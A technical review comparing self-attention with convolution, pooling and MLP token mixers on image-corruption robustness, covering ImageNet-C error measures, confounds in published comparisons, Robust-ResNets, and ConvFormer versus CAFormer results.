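# Self-attention versus convolution, pooling and MLP token mixers under image corruptions

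## Corruption error and the parts of a transformer block

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Through the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over the image. The Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, uses a design from language processing. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers (a token), and combines information across tokens through an operation called self-attention.

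Convolutional networks and transformers both make more mistakes when a photograph is noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed, but transformers often suffer less. Researchers disagree about why. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) attributed this advantage to the self-attention architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) then presented convolutional networks without attention that did as well as a transformer that used similar compute. The most direct test is a token-mixer swap, in which researchers replace self-attention with another operation that moves information between tokens, keep the rest of the network and its training the same, and measure again. Most of the founding experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2024. Understanding them requires knowing how researchers measure corruption error and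 which parts of the network they remove.

### ImageNet-C and its error measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the usual test, ImageNet-C. They started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and damaged every one of them by algorithm in 15 ways:

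- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured salt-and-pepper specks)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, from barely visible to severe. That makes 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, and *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) puts the total at 3.75 million images. Four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) let researchers tune a method without using the main 15. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train networks on ordinary images and use the corruptions only at test time.

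Adversarial attacks are designed to fool a particular network, whereas these corruptions are not. The attacks are a separate subject with different results. Bai and colleagues found that transformers had no advantage against them once the CNN was given the transformer's activation function or trained with suitable parts of its recipe.

Let $E_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images a network gets wrong for corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary is the average corruption error, the plain mean over all 75 combinations:

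$$\text{average corruption error} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a measure that allows for some corruptions being harder than others. They divide the error on each type by the error of AlexNet, the CNN of 2012, on the same type, and then average. The result is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c$$

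The ratio is multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better, and a network worse than AlexNet can score above 100 (SqueezeNet, a very small CNN, scores 104.4).

Dividing by AlexNet's error can give a network a worse score on a corruption where it makes fewer mistakes. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer with 22 million parameters, classifies 55.0% of impulse-noise images correctly, so its error is 45.0%. AlexNet's published mean error on impulse noise is 92.3%, which gives DeiT-S a corruption error of 45.0 / 92.3 = 0.488, or 48.8. On JPEG compression, DeiT-S's error is lower, at 36.0%, but AlexNet's is only 60.7%, so the corruption error rises to 59.3. A percentage point of error also counts about 1.6 times as much on brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%,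 as on impulse noise. Two networks that are good at different corruptions can therefore rank in one order by plain average error and in the opposite order by mCE.

Both measures mix up two things: how good a network is to begin with, and how much it loses. Zhou and colleagues use a ratio to separate them:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

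A network that classifies 79.9% of clean images and 58.0% of corrupted ones correctly has a retention of about 73%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already proposed another correction, the relative mCE. It subtracts the clean error from the corruption error for both the network and AlexNet before dividing one by the other, so it compares how many percentage points each loses.

These two corrections can disagree. ResNet-50, the field's standard CNN, with about 25 million parameters, has a clean error of 23.9%, and its published corruption errors convert to a plain average error of about 61%, a loss of 37 points. AlexNet goes from 43.5% to 78.9%, a loss of 35 points. By points lost, ResNet-50 is slightly more fragile, which matches its relative mCE of 105.0. Yet its retention is 51% against AlexNet's 37%, which looks like a large improvement. Both calculations are correct, but the networks' clean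 accuracies differ so much that "how much it loses" has no single meaning, and no formula can correct for the difference.

### The block and its open slot

A vision transformer is mostly a stack of identical blocks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, gave the block a general description in which one part stays unspecified, and named the result MetaFormer. Let $X$ be a table with $N$ rows, one per token, and $C$ columns, the channels. (A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16 patches gives 196 tokens.) The block does two things in succession:

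$$Y = X + \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X))$$

$$Z = Y + \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Norm rescales the numbers to a standard range. In the first line, TokenMixer stands for whichever operation passes information between tokens. The second line is the channel MLP, which transforms each row of the table separately using two learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ between them. Each line adds its input back to its output through a residual connection, so each step only has to compute a correction to what it received.

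With ordinary layer normalisation, which treats each token separately, the token mixer is the only part of the block where one part of the image can influence another. The normalisation that Yu and colleagues used in their pooling network instead takes its mean and variance over all the tokens, so a little global information passes between them. Many networks also mix neighbouring positions between groups of blocks, where strided convolutions shrink the feature map.

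Self-attention fills the slot as follows. Three learned matrices turn the tokens into queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V\,W_L$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each token receives the average of all the values under its own weights. A last matrix $W_L$ recombines the channels. In practice a layer runs several of these operations side by side, each on a share of the channels; researchers call them heads. The weights depend on the image at hand, so the same two positions may exchange a great deal in one photograph and almost nothing in the next. Every token can reach every other one in a single step, at a cost that grows with the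 square of their number.

Depthwise convolution gives each channel a small filter of its own and slides it over the grid of tokens. With $T_{c,i,j}$ for channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, a 7-by-7 filter computes

$$T'_{c,i,j} = \sum_{p=-3}^{3}\sum_{q=-3}^{3} w_{c,p,q}\,T_{c,\,i+p,\,j+q}$$

Here the weights $w$ are fixed after training and are the same at every position and for every image. In each layer, a token's output depends only on itself and its 48 nearest neighbours, so distant regions can affect each other only through many layers.

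A bare depthwise filter also has far fewer weights than an attention layer. At 384 channels, the four attention matrices hold about 590,000 weights and the 7-by-7 filters about 19,000, so replacing one with the other would shrink the network as well as change how it mixes tokens. In *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, Yu, Si and colleagues (2022) avoid this by placing the filter between two layers, one that doubles the number of channels and one that restores it. The convolutional mixer then has about 627,000 weights, some 6% more than attention. The added layers also let it recombine channels, as self-attention does through $W_V$ and $W_L$.

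Other operations can also serve as the token mixer. Pooling averages each token's neighbourhood, then subtracts the token itself because the residual connection adds it back. It has no learned parameters. A spatial MLP mixes information across all positions, as attention does, but its learned weights are the same for every image. A state-space layer, as in Mamba networks, processes the tokens in sequence and carries a compressed state from one to the next.

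### Why published numbers clash

ImageNet-C results from different papers are often incompatible, in many cases because the papers use two different scales with the same name.

Zhou and colleagues report both measures for a ViT-S that is essentially DeiT-S. It classifies 58.0% of corrupted images correctly, so its average corruption error is 42.0%, and its mCE is 56.2. Bai and colleagues report 42.8 for DeiT-S and label it mCE, and Wang and colleagues report the same figure under the heading "IN-C". That figure is consistent with the plain average error, since it is within one point of 42.0 and more than 13 points below the mCE.

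ResNet-50 offers a second check. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for it, or about 61 as a plain average. Bai and colleagues report an "mCE" of 57.9 for a ResNet-50 that is less than a point better on clean images. That is a modest improvement if 57.9 is a plain average, but if it is scaled to AlexNet's errors, practically the same network has gained almost 19 points.

AlexNet's mean error over the 15 corruption types is 78.9%, so dividing a model's plain average error by 0.789 gives roughly its mCE. The conversion is inexact because the mCE weights the types unequally. For the ViT-S above, it gives 53, while Zhou and colleagues report 56.2. Part of that difference may come from the choice of types. Their detailed results cover 16 corruptions, which include three of the four extras but not zoom blur or elastic stretching, and their average seems to cover those 16.

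Mixing up the two scales matters most when both appear in one column. In their robustness comparison, Yu and colleagues (the 2022 paper) list a large Robust-ResNet, the attention-free design of Wang and colleagues, at an mCE of 34.9. The best of the similar-sized networks around it has 42.6, so the Robust-ResNet appears to be nearly eight points better. But its score is very probably on the wrong scale, because the large networks in the paper by Wang and colleagues have similar scores, between 35.1 and 38.8, on what looks like the plain scale. Converted to the scale of the other rows, 34.9 becomes about 44, in the middle of its neighbours.

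| Source | Network | Printed figure | Label | Scale it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | mCE | divided by AlexNet |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 57.9 | mCE | plain average |
| Zhou and colleagues | ViT-S | 56.2 | mCE | divided by AlexNet |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 42.8 | mCE | plain average |
| Wang and colleagues | DeiT-S | 42.8 | IN-C | plain average |
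| Yu and colleagues | Swin-T | 62.0 | mCE | divided by AlexNet |
| Yu and colleagues | Robust-ResNet | 34.9 | mCE | probably plain average |

Small differences in mCE between papers don't show that one architecture is more robust than another, even when the papers use the same scale. Yu and colleagues report an mCE of 62.0 for Swin-T, a transformer that confines attention to local windows, while Zhou and colleagues report 59.6, a difference of 2.4 points for the same architecture. Zhou and colleagues also report two values for ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN, in the same paper, 54.8 and 53.2.

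Differences in test procedure probably explain some of this. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C were already in use, and takes its AlexNet reference errors from one of them. The official images are also lightly JPEG-compressed after each corruption is applied, so a laboratory that regenerates the corruptions in memory and skips the compression tests on different images. Random variation in training probably matters less, because Wang and colleagues trained their networks three times from different random starts and saw only small differences. Comparisons are safest when one team has tested all the networks with the same pipeline.

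### What a fair swap holds fixed

Even with a shared test pipeline, differences between the networks themselves can affect corruption error. The training recipe is the most likely confound because its effect can be so large. When Zhou and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe, which uses long training and strong image augmentation, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.7 with no change in architecture. Extra training data has a similar effect. Pre-training on a roughly ten times larger dataset lowered the mCE of one of Yu and colleagues' convolutional networks from 51.7 to 47.5.

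Training both networks with the same recipe is the obvious remedy, but it can also be unfair, because a recipe developed for attention may handicap whatever replaces it. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 from its usual optimiser to AdamW, which DeiT uses, its average corruption error rose from 56.9 to 59.3. They dealt with this by training the CNN twice, once with the transformer's exact recipe and once with the best recipe they could find for the CNN, which is more than most swap experiments do.

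Model size is easier to control, but Bai and colleagues point out that early studies compared ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, with a transformer that has 86 million. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, among CNNs alone, going from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 cut the mCE from 73.4 to 66.4.

Compute has to be considered separately from size, since two mixers of equal size can differ a good deal in the number of operations they perform. Depthwise convolution uses so few operations that Wang and colleagues had to widen their networks and adjust the number of blocks to match the compute of DeiT-S. This is a reasonable fix, but it means that width and depth changed along with the mixer.

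The stem, the first layers that turn pixels into tokens, also affects corruption error, although it lies outside the blocks. When Wang and colleagues gave a ResNet with depthwise convolutions the coarse 16-by-16 patches of a Vision Transformer, its average corruption error dropped from 50.1 to 44.3 at roughly the same compute, although it became slightly worse on clean images. A comparison in which only the attention network has coarse patches could therefore attribute to attention an improvement of nearly six points that comes from the stem.

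Clean accuracy is a difficult condition to meet because it results from the swap and can't be set directly. It still has to be close, because differences in accuracy can account for apparent differences in robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded was mostly the case between AlexNet and ResNet-50. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S was 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, and Bai and colleagues considered the comparison unfair. They turned to ResNet-101, which matches DeiT-S in accuracy but has twice as many parameters, so they gave up equal size. Few experiments can meet all the conditions at once, so it helps to ask which condition each one gave up and which model that favoured.

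A clean swap of the token mixer can test whether attention is necessary for robustness to corruption or whether it has any effect on robustness at all. A single attention-free network that withstands corruption as well as a comparable transformer is enough to show that attention is unnecessary, even if the network's stem, filters and normalisation also differ. Such a network is very weak evidence that attention has no effect, because a larger filter or a coarser stem may provide the robustness that attention would have provided. Showing that attention has no effect would require replacing only the mixer and finding that the error on corrupted images is unchanged.

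After finding that pooling worked well in place of attention, Yu and colleagues cautioned in their 2021 paper that this "does not mean the token mixer is insignificant". Results in their 2022 paper support that caution. A network of 73 million parameters whose blocks mixed no tokens still reached 80.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet, but adding pooling raised accuracy to 82.6% without adding parameters.

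## DeiT-S against ResNet-50, and the attention-free network built in reply

The argument that self-attention makes networks more robust rests largely on a comparison of DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size. Bai and colleagues trained each for 100 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set. DeiT-S then classified 76.8% of clean test images correctly, and ResNet-50 76.9%.

Earlier comparisons had not matched models this way. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that the advantage of Vision Transformers on ImageNet-C depended on the amount of pre-training data. Most had an advantage after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ImageNet, and the advantage grew with the still larger JFT-300M. Clean accuracy also predicted corrupted accuracy fairly well, so transformers might have looked robust only because huge datasets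 had made them better classifiers in general. That explanation can't apply to DeiT-S, which trained on ImageNet alone and had no lead in clean accuracy.

### The matched comparison

DeiT-S had an average corruption error of 48.0, compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50. On corrupted images, DeiT-S kept about 68% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 55%.

The two networks had been trained with different recipes, however. ResNet-50 used a standard one, with the momentum-SGD optimiser and a learning rate that dropped tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90. DeiT-S used AdamW, a smoothly falling (cosine) learning rate and three strong augmentations. RandAug distorts training images at random, MixUp blends two images into one, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Training on distorted images could plausibly prepare a network for corrupted ones, so the recipe was an obvious possible explanation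 for the difference in robustness.

Bai and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with the whole DeiT-S recipe, which lowered its error only to 55.6. They then changed one ingredient at a time. The cosine schedule lowered the error slightly, to 56.9, while AdamW raised it. RandAug with MixUp gave the lowest error of the combinations they tried (52.3), and adding CutMix raised it to 54.0.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corruption error (%) | Retention (%) |
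|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 54.7 |
| ResNet-50 | full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-50 | best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 | 63.0 |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S as teacher | 76.7 | 54.2 | 59.7 |
| DeiT-S | DeiT-S recipe | 76.8 | 48.0 | 67.7 |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 as teacher | 76.2 | 49.3 | 66.5 |

They concluded that the recipe was not the key to the gap, and called the effects of training choices subtle. That conclusion seems too strong, because the best recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the networks, more than half. It also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy somewhat, which accounts for 1.1 of the remaining 4.3 points. That leaves the architecture to explain a difference of roughly three points in how much accuracy each network loses under corruption.

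A gap of about that size also appears in their longer runs, which used DeiT's usual 300 epochs and larger ResNets to match its clean accuracy. ResNet-101 had a corruption error of 45.8 against 42.8 for DeiT-S, and ResNet-200 had 40.8 against 38.0 for the larger DeiT-B. In both pairs the ResNet was 0.3 points more accurate on clean images. But these ResNets were trained with DeiT's default recipe, and the 100-epoch experiments had shown that ResNet-50 does better with a different one. More tuning might therefore shrink the three-point gap, though there is no sign that it would eliminate it.

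### Distillation in both directions

Perhaps ResNet-50 could be as robust as DeiT-S if it had better training targets. Bai and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which one network (the student) trains to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). If $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for category $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's, the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

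$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the two agree completely.

With DeiT-S as its teacher, ResNet-50 reached 76.7% on clean images, almost matching the teacher's accuracy, but its corruption error was 54.2, far above the teacher's 48.0. When the roles were swapped, the DeiT-S student had a corruption error of 49.3, which was 6.3 points lower than its ResNet-50 teacher's 55.6.

Distillation improved ResNet-50 by 1.4 points and made DeiT-S worse by 1.3, compared with the same architectures trained without a teacher. Each student moved slightly towards its teacher's performance but stayed close to the level of its own architecture.

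This is good evidence that the training targets don't explain the difference. It is weaker evidence about what a ResNet can learn, because the student only had to match the teacher on training images, none of which came from ImageNet-C. Two networks can agree on nearly every training image and still disagree when fog is added to the same images.

### From "the architecture" to "self-attention"

The argument for attention was that model size, clean accuracy, the training recipe and the training targets did not explain the gap, leaving the architecture as the remaining explanation. Bai and colleagues also found that a hybrid of ResNet and DeiT layers beat ResNet-50 on two other robustness tests. They credited the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures".

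That phrase covers a lot more than self-attention. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in at least these ways:

- DeiT-S cuts the image into 16-by-16 patches that don't overlap. ResNet-50 starts with an overlapping 7-by-7 convolution and a max-pooling step, and reduces resolution only fourfold at first.
- DeiT-S keeps the same 14-by-14 grid of tokens throughout, while ResNet-50 shrinks its feature map in stages, from 56-by-56 to 7-by-7.
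- ResNet-50 places a normalisation layer and an activation function after every convolution. A transformer block has fewer of both, and of different kinds.
- DeiT-S mixes tokens by self-attention over the whole image, and ResNet-50 by 3-by-3 convolutions.

Only the last of these is the token mixer. The measured gap is the combined effect of all of them, including any interactions, and matching recipes and model sizes, however carefully, can't separate their contributions. If the patches alone produced the three-point gap, the table above would show the same results. Distillation can't separate them either, because a ResNet student keeps its stem, normalisation layers and convolutions.

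### A robust network without attention

Wang and colleagues took up this problem a year later. Two of the four authors, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, had also worked on the original comparison, so they were partly correcting their own conclusion.

They trained their small networks with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe. DeiT-S had an average corruption error of 42.8, and ResNet-50 had 51.2. They then built four stronger ResNets with depthwise convolutions, which differ in how the block widens its channels and where it places the depthwise filter. All four used about as much compute as DeiT-S and closed the gap in clean accuracy to within 0.2 points. Their corruption errors were still 4.9 to 7.3 points higher than that of DeiT-S, ranging from 47.7 to 50.1, so the original finding held at first.

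Three further changes, all suggested by transformer design, removed the rest: replacing the stem with 16-pixel patches, enlarging the depthwise filters from 3-by-3 to 11-by-11 (7-by-7 in one network), and keeping only one normalisation layer and one activation function per block. The resulting networks are called Robust-ResNets. Each cell below gives the average corruption error, with clean accuracy in brackets.

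| Starting network | As built | With 16-pixel patches | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 (79.7) | 44.3 (78.5) | 42.3 (79.4) |
| Inverted, filter in the middle | 47.7 (80.0) | 42.5 (77.9) | 42.1 (79.0) |
| Inverted, filter moved up | 47.9 (79.7) | 43.9 (77.9) | 40.9 (79.2) |
| Inverted, filter moved down | 49.0 (79.6) | 43.8 (78.0) | 41.6 (79.9) |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | 42.8 (79.8) | | |

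The last of the four Robust-ResNets is the most convincing because it matches DeiT-S in compute, recipe and clean accuracy, contains no attention, and makes slightly fewer errors on corrupted images. Its error averaged 41.8 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. DeiT-S has only one reported figure, so it is safer to conclude that the network is as robust as DeiT-S than that it is more robust, but equal robustness is enough to show that attention isn't necessary for this level of robustness.

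The patches alone cut the second network's corruption error from 47.7 to 42.5, level with DeiT-S, but clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The other two changes recovered about half of that loss and barely changed the corruption error. In the same network, patches of 8 pixels reduced the corruption error less, to 45.4, but lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Changing the stem also changed the resolution at which most of the network works, so the patches themselves might not have caused the improvement. As a control, Wang and colleagues built a stem from four small convolutions that reduces the resolution by the same factor of 16. With this stem, the second network's clean accuracy stayed at 79.9%, but its corruption error fell only to 46.2, compared with 42.9 for the patch stem in the same set of runs. Robustness therefore depends on how the network gets from pixels to the coarse grid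 as well as on the grid's resolution.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, offer a reason that applies to noise. Suppose each pixel carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the stem averages a $k$-by-$k$ patch with equal weights $1/k^2$. The noise in the output then has variance

$$k^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{k^4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

so doubling the patch width leaves a quarter of the noise. They proved a bound of the same form, $C/k^2$, for any stem whose filter weakens fine detail strongly enough. They also trained ResNet-50s on five small datasets and found that larger stem filters raised accuracy on noisy images.

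Their survey of 1,174 published networks supports the point less well than it appears to. It scores a network by how many places it climbs in the accuracy ranking once the images are noisy, and a network that starts near the bottom has more room to climb. One ViT-B climbs 506 places with 32-pixel patches and 375 with 16-pixel patches, but the 32-pixel version retains slightly less of its accuracy, 78.0% against 78.6%.

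None of the three changes is essential. Wang and colleagues describe large filters as necessary, but their appendix includes networks with patches, fewer normalisation layers and ordinary 3-by-3 filters. One of these has an error of 40.7 at 79.7% clean accuracy, which is better than the same network with 11-by-11 filters. Another network keeps the old ResNet stem and still reaches an error of 42.9, with 81.4% accuracy on clean images and slightly more compute than DeiT-S. There seem to be several ways to reach the robustness of DeiT-S without attention.

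They also repeated the distillation test. With DeiT-S as teacher, the four Robust-ResNets had errors between 41.0 and 42.4, all lower than the teacher's. This is weak evidence about distillation, which changed none of their errors by more than 1.1 points. It does undercut the earlier inference, though, because it shows that redesigned convolutional networks could match the teacher. ResNet-50 had failed to do so because of something in its design.

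Three of the four Robust-ResNets at DeiT-B's scale had a lower error than DeiT-B's 37.9, and the fourth had a higher one, 38.8. The best reached 35.1 with almost the same clean accuracy as DeiT-B. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the small models, because the large Robust-ResNets were trained with ConvNeXt's recipe instead of DeiT's.

### What the reply leaves open

Wang and colleagues never put self-attention into the improved network. They made a fragile CNN robust while keeping convolution as the mixer, and compared the result with a transformer that differs from it in many other ways. Their experiments therefore do not establish whether adding attention to a Robust-ResNet would lower the error by another three points, have no effect, or raise it.

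They don't settle what attention does inside DeiT-S either, since its coarse patches may supply most of its robustness.

Tuning was also unequal. The Robust-ResNets came from a search over patch sizes, filter sizes and the positions of normalisation and activation layers, and the scores that guided it included ImageNet-C. The convolutional networks evidently had much room for improvement, since adding parallel small filters during training took one Robust-ResNet from 41.6 to 38.1. The study used DeiT-S off the shelf, without a similar search. The comparison is a fair way to show that convolution can reach this level, but a poor way to decide which mixer is better when both are tuned equally.

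### ConvNeXt and the choice of opponent

ResNet-50 dates from the mid-2010s, so much of transformers' apparent advantage could come from comparing them with an old design. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) raised this objection in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, using ConvNeXt, which borrows many transformer design choices but mixes tokens by convolution. They also criticised the 100-epoch comparison for weakening DeiT-S to make it match ResNet-50, though the 300-epoch runs had already addressed part of this criticism.

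They compared published networks, nearly all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, leaving each with its own best training recipe, and found no clear winner overall. On accuracy alone, ConvNeXt did rather well. ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B, a transformer of the same size, on all four shifted test sets, for example by 62.5% to 59.6% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Among the larger versions, ConvNeXt-L won on three sets and Swin-L on one.

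None of those four sets is ImageNet-C, so the results are only indirect evidence about noise, blur and compression. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) includes ImageNet-C in a group of robustness tests and finds ViT and ConvNeXt similar on average, under both ordinary supervised training and training on captioned images.

Pinto and colleagues also found a problem that affects every comparison of published networks. They had resized and cropped all test images in one standard way. When they switched to the settings recommended for each network, without changing any weights, the accuracy of a ResNet called BiT-R50x1 rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 24.2% to 23.3%, which put the ResNet ahead.

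Pixel scaling can matter just as much. Networks usually divide pixel values by a constant before processing them, and a smaller constant amplifies noise along with everything else. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one Vision Transformer to recognise pet breeds, once with divisors of about 0.27 and once with 0.5. Its accuracy on noisy images was 76.3% with the smaller divisors and 87.2% with the larger ones. The gap between DeiT-S and the best ResNet-50 was less than half as large.

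### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover many more networks but still disagree on whether transformers as a family are ahead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 published networks and measured corruption robustness by retention on ImageNet-C. It found transformers more robust than CNNs of equal average accuracy, and presented this as extending the result by Bai and colleagues. However, it also found that larger training sets improve corruption robustness in both families. An average over a family can hide much variation between old and new designs, and it doesn't separate the effect of the mixer from that of the rest of the network.

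In studies that list ConvNeXt separately from older CNNs, its results tend to be close to those of the transformers. One example is *uTHCD-C* (October 2026), a corruption benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, which reports errors relative to those of VGG16, an older CNN that scores 1.00. ConvNeXt has the lowest score at 0.75, followed by Swin at 0.83, and the other CNNs range from 0.91 to 1.85. The gap between ConvNeXt and Swin is about as large as the variation in Swin's score across data splits, so it is not strong evidence that ConvNeXt is better.

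*Family Matters* (2025) found the same grouping on ImageNet-C, but only under some conditions. Its networks keep adapting to the corrupted images during the test, using a method that hides part of each image. When the method hid patches, older CNNs had high errors, while ViTs and ConvNeXts had much lower ones. When it instead hid low spatial frequencies, which carry the broad layout of a scene, two ConvNeXts dropped to almost chance level from defocus blur onwards. ViT-L/16 remained stable, but ViT-B/16 landed in the middle, with the traditional CNNs, so attention alone can't explain the larger ViT's stability.

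Most published networks differ in their training data, but OpenAI trained versions of CLIP, its model for matching images to captions, with ResNet and ViT image encoders on the same data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares these versions on six kinds of images. For each kind, a language model chose suitable corruptions from a list that included rotations and flips as well as noise and blur. The errors below are relative to those of a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, which scores 1.00 by definition.

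| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Food | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| Manufacturing | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Medical | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Faces | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Satellite | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.23 |

ViT-B/16 beats both ResNets on five of the six. On manufacturing images, ResNet-101 beats every ViT in the study except one version of ViT-L/14. Much of this matches the models' accuracy on clean images. ResNet-101 classified 77% of the clean manufacturing images correctly and ViT-B/16 65%, while on clean food images ViT-B/16 led 81% to 72%.

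Koddenbrock and colleagues also report a relative corruption error, which counts only the accuracy lost to corruption. By this measure, ResNet-101 loses to ViT-B/16 on manufacturing images, where it had won, and wins on food and medical images, where it had lost. The ViT still leads on four of the six image domains, but the lead is modest and the study did not match the encoders' sizes. CLIP's ResNets also aren't purely convolutional, since they combine their final feature map with an attention layer. Identical training data remove one large confound from the original comparison, but the stem, normalisation layers and block design remain confounds.

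*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, still attributes the robustness of Vision Transformers to natural changes in images largely to a "shape bias" of self-attention, meaning a tendency to classify by overall shape, whereas CNNs rely on texture. If attention produced this bias, networks with attention should do consistently better on images with misleading textures. Pinto and colleagues tested this with pictures whose texture comes from a different category than their shape. ViT-L/16 stood out with 47% accuracy, but ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were practically tied at 31%, and Swin-B, which also uses attention, had 27%. On a similar test, which used ImageNet images repainted in other styles, all four Robust-ResNets of Wang and colleagues scored between 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S.

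## The same backbone with convolution or with attention

The Robust-ResNet experiments compared a convolutional network with a transformer that differed from it in many ways besides the token mixer. Yu and colleagues came much closer to changing only the mixer in 2022, when they introduced two families of networks, ConvFormer and CAFormer. Both consist of MetaFormer blocks in four stages, with the same depth and widths at each size. ConvFormer mixes tokens by convolution in every block, while CAFormer uses convolution in the first two stages and self-attention in the last two.

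### The two families and their corruption errors

In both families, a 7-by-7 convolution with stride 4 turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-by-56 grid of tokens. A smaller strided convolution before each later stage halves the width of the grid, to 28, 14 and finally 7. The smallest size, S18, has 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in its four stages, so replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages changes 12 of its 18 blocks. In the three larger sizes (S36, M36 and B36), it changes 21 of 36. The first two stages keep convolution because attention over so many tokens (3,136 in the first stage) would require too much computation.

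ConvFormer and CAFormer models have nearly the same size and compute. ConvFormer-S18 has 27 million parameters and needs 3.9 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 26 million and 4.1 billion for CAFormer-S18. ConvFormer-B36 has 100 million parameters and needs 22.6 billion operations, compared with 99 million and 23.2 billion for CAFormer-B36. Both families trained for 300 epochs with the same image augmentations. They also use the same stem, which accounted for much of the gap between DeiT-S and the ResNets.

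The table gives the mCE at 224 pixels, scaled to AlexNet's errors, with clean accuracy in brackets. The lower half covers networks trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and then on ordinary ImageNet (ImageNet-1K).

| Training data | Size | ConvFormer | CAFormer | Gap in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | S18 | 51.7 (83.0) | 47.4 (83.6) | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | S36 | 47.1 (84.1) | 44.7 (84.5) | 2.4 |
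| ImageNet-1K | M36 | 46.5 (84.5) | 42.6 (85.2) | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | B36 | 46.3 (84.8) | 42.6 (85.5) | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-21K first | S18 | 47.5 (83.7) | 44.8 (84.1) | 2.7 |
| ImageNet-21K first | S36 | 41.0 (85.4) | 38.5 (85.8) | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-21K first | M36 | 38.4 (86.1) | 35.2 (86.6) | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-21K first | B36 | 35.0 (87.0) | 31.8 (87.4) | 3.2 |

CAFormer has the lower error in all eight pairs. The average gap is 3.6 points of mCE without the extra data and 2.9 with it. The 3.6-point gap equals a little under three percentage points of unnormalized error, about as much as the architecture seemed to contribute in the comparison of DeiT-S with well-trained ResNets.

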